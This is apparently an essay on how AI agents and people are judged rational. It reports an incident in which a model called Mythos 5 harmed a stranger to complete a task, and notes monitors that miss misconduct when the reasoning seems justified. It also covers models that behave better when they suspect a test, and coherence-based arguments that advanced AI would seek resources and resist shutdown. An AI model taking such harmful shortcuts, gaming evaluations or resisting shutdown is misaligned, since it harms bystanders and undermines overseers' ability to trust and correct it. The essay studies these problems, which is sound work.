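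Anthropic also covers long tasks in which a model meets an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission. It asks Claude to avoid motivated reasoning that would justify cheating, and to be especially careful before deciding that a situation is unreal or that a limit does not apply. If the task cannot be done as specified, Claude can just report that. This guidance preceded the July failure by six months and describes it very closely, so Anthropic had anticipated the fault but had not managed to train it out of Mythos 5.

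Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes it as the company's best aligned so far, and as good at acting cautiously and respecting the limits of a task. In OpenAI's own test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misconduct, Astra avoided unintended results better than its competitors. Outside confirmation is harder to get, and Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

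These documents help a tester by stating an aim to judge conduct against. The charity could do the same for its booking agent by writing down that fares and sleep both matter and that the agent should ask if it is unsure. Somebody would still need to decide whether a particular booking fit that description.

### Sounding reasonable

A sceptic could say that this testing mostly rewards models for sounding reasonable. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain themselves, so they can produce a sensible-sounding opinion about negligence or consent whether or not it affects what they do. The July incident supports this objection, since Mythos 5 would have said in an interview that attacking a stranger was wrong.

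The objection is strong against questionnaires but much weaker against work samples. Epoch's graders assessed the finished work, so a persuasive description could not make up for a bad graphic. Interviews also have some value, because Mythos 5's answers showed that it could recognise the harm from the information it had. Ignorance therefore does not excuse its behaviour, and teaching it more facts about consent or property would probably not help.

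Reasonable-sounding explanations can also mislead the people or programs that supervise an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which one of the company's monitoring systems would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. A supervisor should therefore check the facts a justification depends on. For example, if the booking agent writes that the traveller does not mind arriving at 3 a.m., someone can ask the traveller whether that is true.

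Observing conduct does not fully solve the problem, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reconstructions, but its reasoning also contained more signs that it suspected an evaluation, which may explain part of the improvement. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 30% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see the shortcut in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of tests. If a later version behaves the same way in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, testers will see the shortcut in 1.5% of them, and the agent will appear four times as safe.

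For this reason, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, since this sometimes happens in real surroundings too. The charity has an advantage over a laboratory because its agent's everyday bookings are real. It can review a random sample of them and ask the travellers how they slept, at least as long as it can tolerate the agent's mistakes.

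## Where the standards disagree: human experiments and limited computation

The agent that attacked a stranger to finish a task may have had coherent preferences. People's behaviour can also pass one standard and fail another. The table gives four cases. People often call the last one irrational, although it passes all three standards.

| Case | Decision-theoretic rationality | Logical consistency | Practical reasonableness |
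|---|---|---|---|
| The six-dollar agent | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| An author who believes every claim in a book but expects a mistake somewhere | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A gambler who avoids unknown odds | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A player who turns down $2 because another player would keep $8 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Some of these verdicts are arguable. The author in the preface paradox passes the first standard only if their choices follow their probabilities. Savage would probably have called the gambler unreasonable too. Psychologists and economists have tested thousands of people on problems like these but still disagree about how to interpret the results.

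### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

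Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by how well a description fits a stereotype. When they left out Linda's description and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. With the description, the error was hard to remove:

- 57% still made it when the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".
- 56% made it when choosing which statement they would bet on to win $10.
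- 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it.

Errors were easier to reduce in a different problem, about heart attacks among men in a health survey. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage" cut the error rate from 65% to 25%.

The usual answer to the Linda problem is incoherent, so it fails the decision-theoretic standard. But someone can give it without having contradictory beliefs about Linda, since they may believe outright only that she is a feminist. The answer may also be sensible in conversation. Tversky and Kahneman accept that "a feminist bank teller" could be the better reply to someone who asks what Linda is up to these days, because it is more informative. Betting on "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" is still a mistake, because a bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet does and sometimes when it doesn't.

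Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people don't understand "probability" in its mathematical sense. Listeners assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, but Linda's description is irrelevant to the comparison if "probability" is meant mathematically. Of 18 students in Munich, 15 made the conjunction error. When the researchers asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word, only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who made the error gave no mathematical explanation.

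This probably accounts for some of the errors. But the sample was tiny, and the students explained the word after answering, so they may have been describing what they had just done. This explanation also can't account for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, which didn't use the word. Students chose a sequence and could win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does. Among those playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

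Later studies replicated the Linda effect but often found it to be smaller. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested 361 students. Working alone and unpaid, 58% were wrong. This fell to 33% when a correct answer earned $4, and to 10% when paid students could first discuss the problem in groups of three. If one student who saw the answer could always convince the other two, that 10% would have been about 4% (0.33³), so some students apparently failed to persuade their partners. Removing the word "single" from Linda's description cut the unpaid error rate to 36%. Payment usually helps less than it did here. Across published experiments, about 45% of unpaid participants and 55% of paid ones answered correctly.

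Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Changing the second phrase to "bank tellers and are feminists" made no real difference, which counts against the idea that people misread "and". But for James, a dropout from a bohemian family, estimates were not higher for Republican artists than for Republicans. Each participant saw only one description of Linda, so the experiment shows a bias in the group's estimates but doesn't show that any one person was incoherent.

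### Four cards

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must pick which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are A and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, report that in early experiments 4% of people chose these two, while 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone.

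This result has held up well. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among people who gave one of the four most studied answers, 19% were right for abstract rules, 29% for everyday rules, such as one about how people travel to a destination, and 64% for rules about what is allowed, such as that beer drinkers must be over 19. Leaving out the other answers raises these percentages. In one abstract experiment, 20 of 351 participants were right, which is 9% of those who gave one of the four answers but 6% of everyone. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) put the usual figure for abstract rules at under 10%.

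The explanation is much less settled. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories and favour one in which people differ in their insight into the value of finding a counterexample. Critics quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reply that this model often fits the data badly, and that the data are not enough to determine its parameters.

The beer rule changes the task as well as the topic, because participants look for people breaking the rule instead of testing whether it is true. The psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed that people have a mental procedure for catching cheats. Fiddick (2003) explains in *Is There a Faculty of Deontic Reasoning?* that this procedure selects the cards for whoever took a benefit and whoever did not meet the requirement for it, which happen to be the logically correct ones. If Cosmides is right, success with the beer rule doesn't show that someone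 understands the logic.

People who choose the wrong cards fail to see which facts would conflict with the rule, but they don't commit themselves to a contradiction, so their mistake isn't strictly a failure of logical consistency. Oaksford and Chater argue that by the standards of probability it may not be a mistake. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. They can question a tripe eater (the A card), a tripe avoider (K), a person who feels sick (2) or a person who feels well (7).

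Say that a tenth of people eat tripe, that a tenth of those who avoid it feel sick anyway, and that the investigator thinks it equally likely that tripe always causes sickness and that it has no effect. If tripe causes sickness, 53% of sick people have eaten it. If it has no effect, only 10% have, so a sick person's answer is quite informative. Among people who feel well, the figures are 0% and 10%, so the answer will usually be "no" either way. Oaksford and Chater measure a card's value by how much uncertainty it should remove. The investigator starts with one bit of uncertainty, and their formula gives:

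- Tripe eater: 0.76 bits
- Sick person: 0.16 bits
- Well person: 0.05 bits
- Tripe avoider: 0 bits

People prefer the four cards in the same order. The result depends on both properties being rare. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick, it would be more useful to ask the well person than the sick one.

This defends the habit better than it defends the answer, because people seem to be using a good method for a different problem. When an experimenter asks whether a rule is true of four cards on a table, there is no larger population to learn about, and nothing on the back of the 2 could break the rule.

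### Unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball comes out than if a black one does. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring red to black implies that P(red) > P(black). The other preference implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because yellow pays the same under both bets in each comparison. In the Allais paradox, people violate the same principle even though they know the odds.

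The choices involve no contradictory beliefs, since a person can have no view about how many balls are black. It is less clear whether they are a mistake. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) wrote that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases, and called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly". Tversky and Kahneman reserve the word "fallacy" for judgements that most people would, after a suitable explanation, accept as real errors. The choices Ellsberg described may not qualify, because people who understand the conflict with the axioms often stand by them.

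But avoiding unknown odds can cost money. Suppose someone holds a ticket on black and a ticket on "red or yellow", and would pay $5 to exchange the first for red and $5 to exchange the second for "black or yellow". Exactly one of their two tickets will pay whichever ball is drawn, both before and after the exchanges, so they would spend $10 for nothing. Someone who considered both tickets together would see this and refuse, so only a person who considers each exchange separately loses money.

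Caution is sensible if whoever filled the urn is also taking the bets, but less so if the player may choose between black and yellow. A player who tosses a coin to choose the color has a one in three chance of winning, the same as with red, however many balls are black.

Many later experiments have found that people avoid unknown odds, and at least one small language model does too. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a similar urn but varied the chance of red until people were indifferent between the bets. The assumption that people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than the rival principles did, and aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary effect.

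### Turning down money

The economist Werner Güth and colleagues published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum, such as $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing. Someone who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

Most people don't play the ultimatum game like this. In a 2004 analysis of 37 papers, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society played as the selfish model predicts, but the societies clearly didn't share one idea of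 a fair offer either.

Rejecting $2 breaks none of the three standards, because none of them requires people to care only about money. A player might, for example, value an outcome at their own payoff minus half the difference between the two payoffs. Accepting $2 when the other player keeps $8 is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from rejecting it. Accepting $3 is worth 3 − 2 = 1. This player has coherent preferences and will reject any offer below $2.50.

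This utility function implies that people reject offers of the same percentages whatever the stakes. Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested stakes worth up to about 1,600 hours' pay in north-east India, and players rejected almost no offers at the highest stakes. These players can still be coherent, because concern about fairness can grow more slowly than the value of the money. Their choices also seem reasonable, since giving up $2 is a cheap way to protest against a greedy offer, but few people would advise a poor family to give up several months' wages for the same purpose.

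### Do the experiments show that people are irrational?

Tversky and Kahneman compared errors of judgement to optical illusions, which psychologists study because they reveal how normal vision works. They said this approach does not assume people are inept. But they suspected that people's beliefs are deeply incoherent, and did not think the errors were just noise on top of a coherent set of beliefs.

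In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, the Oxford philosopher Cohen (2012) argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He held that we arrive at the rules of good reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences and organizing them into a tidy system. A theory of people's underlying competence in reasoning rests on the same intuitions, so that competence must conform to the rules. Cohen therefore attributed poor performance in experiments to slips, a lack of mathematical training, or the experimenter's use of the wrong rule.

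The argument works only if careful reflection leads people to endorse good rules, and it may not. Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% of the students found the second argument more convincing, although it is the bad one. Cohen could answer that they hadn't reflected for long enough, and people do generally accept the probability rule when they see it in abstract form. But if reflection counts as long enough only when it reaches the right answer, the claim that people are competent becomes very hard to test.

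Gerd Gigerenzer defends human reasoning on more empirical grounds. He and Hertwig object to "content-blind" norms, under which only the words "probability" and "and" matter in the Linda problem. Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules of thumb can match or beat complicated calculations in environments that suit them. When he and Daniel Goldstein asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants, about two-thirds of American students and all the German students correctly chose San Diego, although the Germans knew less about both cities. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and could pick the city they recognised, a rule that works because big cities are more likely to be famous. It fails where fame is a poor guide to size, so one has to know something about the environment before trusting it.

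In work they summarised in 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on college admission tests were more likely to give the textbook answers to the Linda problem and the abstract selection task. They also found that students who made errors on one task were more likely to make them on others, which would not happen if errors were random slips. The link with test scores counts against the view that experimenters are applying the wrong rules, because there would then be no reason for the most able people to follow those rules more often.

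This is good evidence that not every error is a slip, but weaker evidence that the textbook answers are right, because students who do well on tests may simply be better at guessing what a tester means. Stanovich and West also found some problems about background frequencies where the pattern disappeared or reversed. We therefore have to settle the dispute one task at a time. Choosing the losing bet in the die game is hard to defend on any reading of the question. The popular answers about Linda and the cards are partly defensible, and people's choices in the ultimatum game are irrational only if we assume that people are selfish.

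### Thinking has a price

Some failures to meet the ideal standards are unavoidable, because no known method can quickly check every large set of beliefs for consistency. Trying every combination of 100 independent yes-or-no beliefs would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion combinations a second.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also cite results by Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel, which imply that no program can answer every question of certain kinds, however long it runs. They mention the argument that striving for perfect rationality is therefore futile. That seems too strong, since an agent can get closer to an ideal it will never reach. The charity's booking agent is also far more likely to run out of time than to meet a question it couldn't answer even with unlimited time.

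Herbert Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, or taking the first option that meets a chosen aspiration level. This can be better than looking for the best option. For example, suppose the charity has put a dollar value on lost sleep, so that each itinerary has one total cost. The 400 possible itineraries have costs spread evenly between $200 and $300, and examining each one costs $2 in computing and staff time.

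The agent has found an itinerary that costs $215. The next one it examines has a 15% chance of being cheaper, and if it is, the average saving will be $7.50. The expected saving from another check is therefore 0.15 × $7.50, or about $1.13, but the check costs $2. The agent should stop, even though the list almost certainly contains cheaper itineraries.

More generally, if the best itinerary so far costs y dollars, another check saves (y − 200)²/200 dollars on average. This equals the $2 cost of a check when y is 220, so the agent should accept the first itinerary that costs $220 or less. It will examine about five, spend $10 on checking and book one for about $210, for a total of $220. If it examined all 400, it would find an itinerary for about $200 but spend $800 on checking.

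Stuart Russell's four notions of rationality correspond to different agents in this example:

- An agent with *perfect rationality* books the cheapest itinerary at once. It can do so only if thinking costs nothing.
- An agent with *calculative rationality* examines all 400 and names the cheapest, however long that takes.
- An agent with *metalevel rationality* decides before each check whether the check is worth making, and always decides correctly. It stops at $220, but working out when to stop also takes time, and this notion ignores that cost.
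- An agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the best program for its hardware. Here that might be a single line telling it to accept anything that costs $220 or less, because the designer has already done the sums.

Bounded optimality is the only one of the four notions that a real machine can always achieve, because some program must be the best that a given machine can run. Finding that program may still be very hard, so Russell and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets this goal if it can match the best program when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. All four notions rely on maximising expected utility, as *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* points out, so they are no better than the original theory for judging whether an agent's goals are good.

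A boundedly optimal agent can also fail a coherence test. If a $215 itinerary is listed before a $205 one on Monday, the agent books the first without looking at the second. If the order is reversed on Tuesday, it books the $205 one. A tester who sees only the bookings will wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences conflict. The agent would pick the cheaper itinerary if it examined both, but always examining both would waste money.

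Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to people in what they call *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, lists the available mental operations and the time and effort each takes, and works out which strategy makes the best use of them. The researcher then compares that strategy with what people do, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. For example, people who estimate a number often start from a figure they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it. This makes sense if each adjustment takes effort and the later ones improve the estimate only slightly. If so, people should adjust further when errors matter more and less when time matters more, and Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found both effects.

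Any behaviour can look optimal if the researcher chooses afterwards how much weight to give time and effort, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Lieder and Griffiths's approach avoids this problem when it makes new predictions, as it did about the effect of the price of time. It explains less about the Linda problem, where the right answer takes almost no calculation. Small payments reduce the errors, so some people were probably saving effort, but a third of the paid students in Charness and colleagues' study still got it wrong.

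### Does coherence matter for its own sake?

If coherence takes time and money, one can ask what it is good for. John Broome, who counts only structural requirements as requirements of rationality, is inclined to think people have a reason to meet those requirements for their own sake, but admits he cannot prove it.

Niko Kolodny, in a series of papers that began with *Why Be Rational?* in 2005, argues that there is no reason to keep one's attitudes coherent for its own sake. Doing so would be mere "psychic tidiness", which is hardly worth having in the way that friendship or knowledge is. People should instead respond to the reasons for each attitude, and coherence will mostly follow. If the invitation gives Tuesday as the meeting date, the muddled agent has good reason to drop its note that arriving on Wednesday is on time. Dropping the note removes the conflict, so a further rule against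 conflicts would add nothing.

Kolodny also has to explain why incoherence feels like a fault to the person who is incoherent. He answers that someone who believes they have conclusive reason to do something, but doesn't intend to do it, is failing by their own judgment. On his account, the pressure they feel comes from the reasons they think they have.

The difficult cases are those in which reasons permit each of several attitudes but not all of them together. Suppose two seaside towns would suit a staff retreat equally well, and the booking agent reserves a train to one and a hotel in the other. Each booking seems permissible on its own, but the combination is a mistake. Kolodny can reply that once the train is booked, the agent has no reason to book a hotel in the other town, because it no longer helps anyone. This reply works for plans, because a bad combination of plans usually defeats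 their purpose. It works less well for tastes. Someone may prefer vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to lemon, and lemon to vanilla, with no reason against any one of these preferences. If nobody ever offers them a series of trades that would leave them worse off, Kolodny has little to criticise, but Broome can still say that the three preferences together are irrational.

For beliefs, some evidence from AI forecasters fits Kolodny's view, because training them for accuracy improved their coherence, but enforcing coherence did not reliably improve their accuracy. Broome could accept both results, since a requirement of rationality need not be a good training target.

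## Must an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Broome and Kolodny disagree about whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. Several writers on AI risk predict that capable machines, including those not yet built, will become coherent because incoherent agents get less of what they want. They expect this whether or not coherence is worth having for its own sake.

### The argument in five steps

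1. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, someone could offer it a series of choices that leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than it needed to be.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid such losses.
3. So advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.
4. This lets us predict some of what they will do. Whatever they want, they will probably gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help them get it.
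5. So advanced AI systems are likely to be dangerous.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of this argument in 2007, claiming that the preferences of any agent without exploitable weaknesses "must be representable by a utility function". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a large family of coherence theorems that "all end up pointing at the same set of core properties".

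One of Yudkowsky's examples involves no trader. A hospital administrator called Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. If he reversed both decisions, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. His plan is a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that some available alternative beats by the agent's own preferences whatever happens. If no such improvement is left, his decisions will look as though he had put one price on a life, even if the idea of pricing lives appals him. (Very large purchases can complicate this.)

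Robert can rank any two budgets by counting lives. An administrator who cared about lives and medical research, but had no view on how to trade one off against the other, might not be able to rank them.

The conclusion matters to AI safety because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, researchers typically describe the danger of deceptive AI as a mismatch between the utility function a machine has learned and the one people intended. If advanced AI systems have no utility function, they could still deceive people, but we would need another way to describe what had gone wrong.

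### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem states the first premise. The theorems that people cite for it prove other things:

- The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to a formula. They don't mention losses or exploitation.
- The Dutch book theorem does concern guaranteed losses, but it restricts an agent's probabilities and places no limit on its preferences.
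- The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It covers policies for acting on observations. A policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible situation a chance. But the theorem assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments are supposed to fill this gap. They have disputable premises, however, so their conclusions are not theorems.

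Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody lists every assumption when describing a theorem in ordinary English. Shah also offered a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. Suppose an agent would pay $2 to move from itinerary C to B, and $3 to move from B to A. If it never loses money on a round trip, it must demand at least $5 to move from A back to C. Thornley answered that this rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent puts a price on every swap.

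By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley has the better case. Leaving out a technical condition is often harmless, but the one left out here, completeness, is a large part of what the argument is meant to establish. John Wentworth, a researcher who hopes to find a better theorem, concedes that existing theorems assume properties that powerful agents do not obviously have. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as any real machine would be.

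### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the charity cares about its travellers' time and about carbon emissions, but has never told its booking agent how to weigh them against each other. The agent holds a ticket for a fast flight, A, which it could swap for a slow train, B. It has no preference between them. Let A-minus be the same flight with $10 less in the travel budget. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has no preference between A-minus and B either.

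Thornley calls the agent's attitude a *preferential gap*, which is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the flight and the train, losing $10 would be enough to make it prefer the train to A-minus. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have a preferential gap, since adding a dollar to the egg need not make them prefer it.

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to exploit such gaps. A trader first offers to swap the agent's flight for the train at no charge. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the original flight in exchange for the train and a $10 fee. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept. It now has A-minus, the flight less $10, although it could have kept A.

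The agent's preferences allow this loss but do not force it, because refusing either swap would suit the agent just as well. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A must refuse A-minus and keep the train, so it loses nothing and goes against none of its preferences.

Thornley argues that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw both options would not have turned down A.

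In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that there is a compelling money pump for completeness. It relies on *decision-tree separability*, the premise that only the options still ahead should matter. Thornley's policy violates this premise because an agent that was given the train at the start may take A-minus, while an agent that swapped its flight for the train may not, although both have the same options ahead of them. If separability holds, the second agent may take A-minus too, so its preferences permit it to pay for something it could have kept for free.

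This may be a good defence of completeness as a requirement of rationality, but the argument about AI depends on a prediction of how AI systems will behave. An AI system that follows Thornley's policy keeps its money, even if philosophers conclude that it was irrational to consider the past. The system does need a memory, because a booking agent that starts every conversation afresh could accept the train in the morning and pay to return to the flight in the afternoon.

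Doubts about completeness also weaken the case for the other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and something close to continuity all assume completeness. The argument against cyclic preferences still holds, but an agent can avoid them and still be far from maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky replied that wherever an agent has no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, since the agent would not object. That does not answer Thornley, because an agent with Thornley's policy does object to the last swap. Yudkowsky's better reply was that a rock never trades badly, because it has no preferences, but nobody worries about rocks. He asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future and avoids dominated strategies, yet does not look like an expected utility maximiser.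 Thornley's agent could be fairly capable, though. It can find the cheapest flight and the cheapest train even if it has no preference between them.

Another objection was that an agent facing unpredictable offers would have to fill the gaps in its preferences in advance, or risk ending up with something worse than what it had given up. Thornley answered that an agent with complete preferences can be unlucky in the same way. Wentworth also argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and Sami Petersen replied that they need not.

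One reader observed that an agent that follows the policy behaves roughly as though it had picked a utility function at random and then maximised it. Once the booking agent has taken the train and refused to pay to go back, its choices match those of an agent that valued the train at least as highly as the flight. This brings the two sides considerably closer, but it does little to support the prediction, because nothing in the agent's preferences determined that it would take the train. With a new traveller next week, it may keep the flight.

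### Would avoiding exploitation be worth the trouble?

The philosopher Adam Bales, writing in *Philosophical Studies*, accepts that money pumps exist for violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but still thinks the simple argument fails. One reason is that an agent can violate continuity without facing a guaranteed loss. It might refuse to accept any risk of a traveller's death, however small, in exchange for any saving. It would then pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. This looks extravagant, but the agent gets a little safety for its dollar. A designer might even want a machine to treat some outcomes this way. Bales suggests dropping continuity, or keeping it as a simplifying assumption without claiming that exploitation enforces it.

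Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, control the right goods and want to exploit the agent. Most people who exploit others use lies, threats or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those.

The pressure to fix a cycle in an agent's preferences depends much more on who trades with the agent than on how irrational the cycle looks. Suppose airlines happen to offer the swapping agent the right three exchanges in the right order twice a year, at a cost of $30 each time. The cycle costs the charity $60 a year, and nobody would spend $5,000 on retraining to remove it. But if a dishonest reseller discovered the cycle and ran the agent around it once a minute, the charity would lose $1,800 an hour.

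Some successful institutions have preferences that a trader could exploit. Bales imagines a company with three directors who vote on everything. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences form a cycle, even though each director's own preferences may be consistent. Companies face fierce competition and still vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits. The comparison with AI is only suggestive, since no competitor can make a board vote on the same three options a million times.

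Making an agent coherent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on improving its knowledge of finance, which might protect it from more losses. Maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, though approximations can be manageable. Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder, because an agent that notices more differences has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

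An AI system that could redesign itself might not want to remove cycles in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor. It might break the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to exchange C for A. But the designer prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that competition and training will probably push AI systems towards coherence, mostly in situations they often meet or in which somebody is likely to exploit them. This claim is much weaker than the third step of the argument, but much easier to believe. It fits the uneven record of current models, which seldom have cyclic preferences among very different outcomes but can give incoherent probabilities when asked each question in a separate conversation.

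Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but suggests that a powerful machine might still look coherent to us because we would be unable to see where it went wrong. That seems too pessimistic about testers. Andrews and Sarkar found Dutch books against recent models with a simple search over the models' answers, and a person doesn't need to be good at forecasting to add up probabilities. But the machine could run the same search on itself, so a tester may find only the faults that the machine had too little to gain from fixing.

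### From maximising utility to pursuing goals

The fourth step claims that if advanced AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility, as the first three steps conclude, then we can predict something worrying about it. Shah denies this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, because any behaviour fits some utility function, however strange. This is the individuation problem again, and Bales likewise concludes that we can predict nothing from "it maximises expected utility" until we know what the utility function is like.

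Shah also considers a world without chance, in which a machine knows exactly what each action will lead to. Most of the axioms are about gambles, so in that world they require only that the machine's preferences be transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. A machine that wanted to take over would be just as dangerous there, but nobody could conclude that a machine wants to take over merely from learning that its preferences are transitive.

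Shah rejects only the inference that an intelligent machine must pursue goals. People may deliberately build machines that do, because they want things done, and Shah has since said that this is likely. The danger then comes from what people choose to build, and the theorems add little to the argument that AI is dangerous.

In a later reply, Yudkowsky argued that Shah had missed how the argument works. He said that a machine could in theory value going round in circles, but that training that grades it on later outcomes would penalise circular behaviour and so remove such preferences. He added that evolution did the same to animals, which mostly act as though they rank what they want. Other participants answered that this adds another premise, that the machine cares mainly about future outcomes. The premise may well be true of a system that developers train on long tasks with checkable results,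 but it is a claim about training methods.

Some writers have tried to say which utility functions count. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic and proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function predicts it more briefly than other descriptions do. "It tries to win" is a short description of a chess program that predicts many of its moves. A utility function for a robot that twitches at random would have to list every twitch, so it would be no shorter than a list of the behaviour itself. Wentworth would name a resource, such as money or energy, before checking whether a system gets the most out of it. Few systems would pass that test, so finding one that does is informative, even though every system gets the most out of something.

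Even a machine with a goal in the world need not seek unlimited resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares tried to prove mathematically that a wide range of goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Their result appears to depend on the assumption that more resources let the agent achieve strictly higher utility. If the booking agent can already buy the best ticket for $300, another million dollars seems to make no difference, though a determined maximiser might still seek it to raise the chance of a successful trip from 0.999 to 0.9999. Whether it would try depends on what else it values and what it would have to give up.

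### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a more modest claim against Shah, that coherence arguments imply some force towards goal-directed behaviour. By this she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions for the force to change an agent without outside help:

- The agent can detect its incoherence, which may be hard if the fault lies in a combination of preferences that it has never listed.
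- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of a loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead decide that losing the money was fine, because each of the trades was an improvement.
- It can alter its own preferences.

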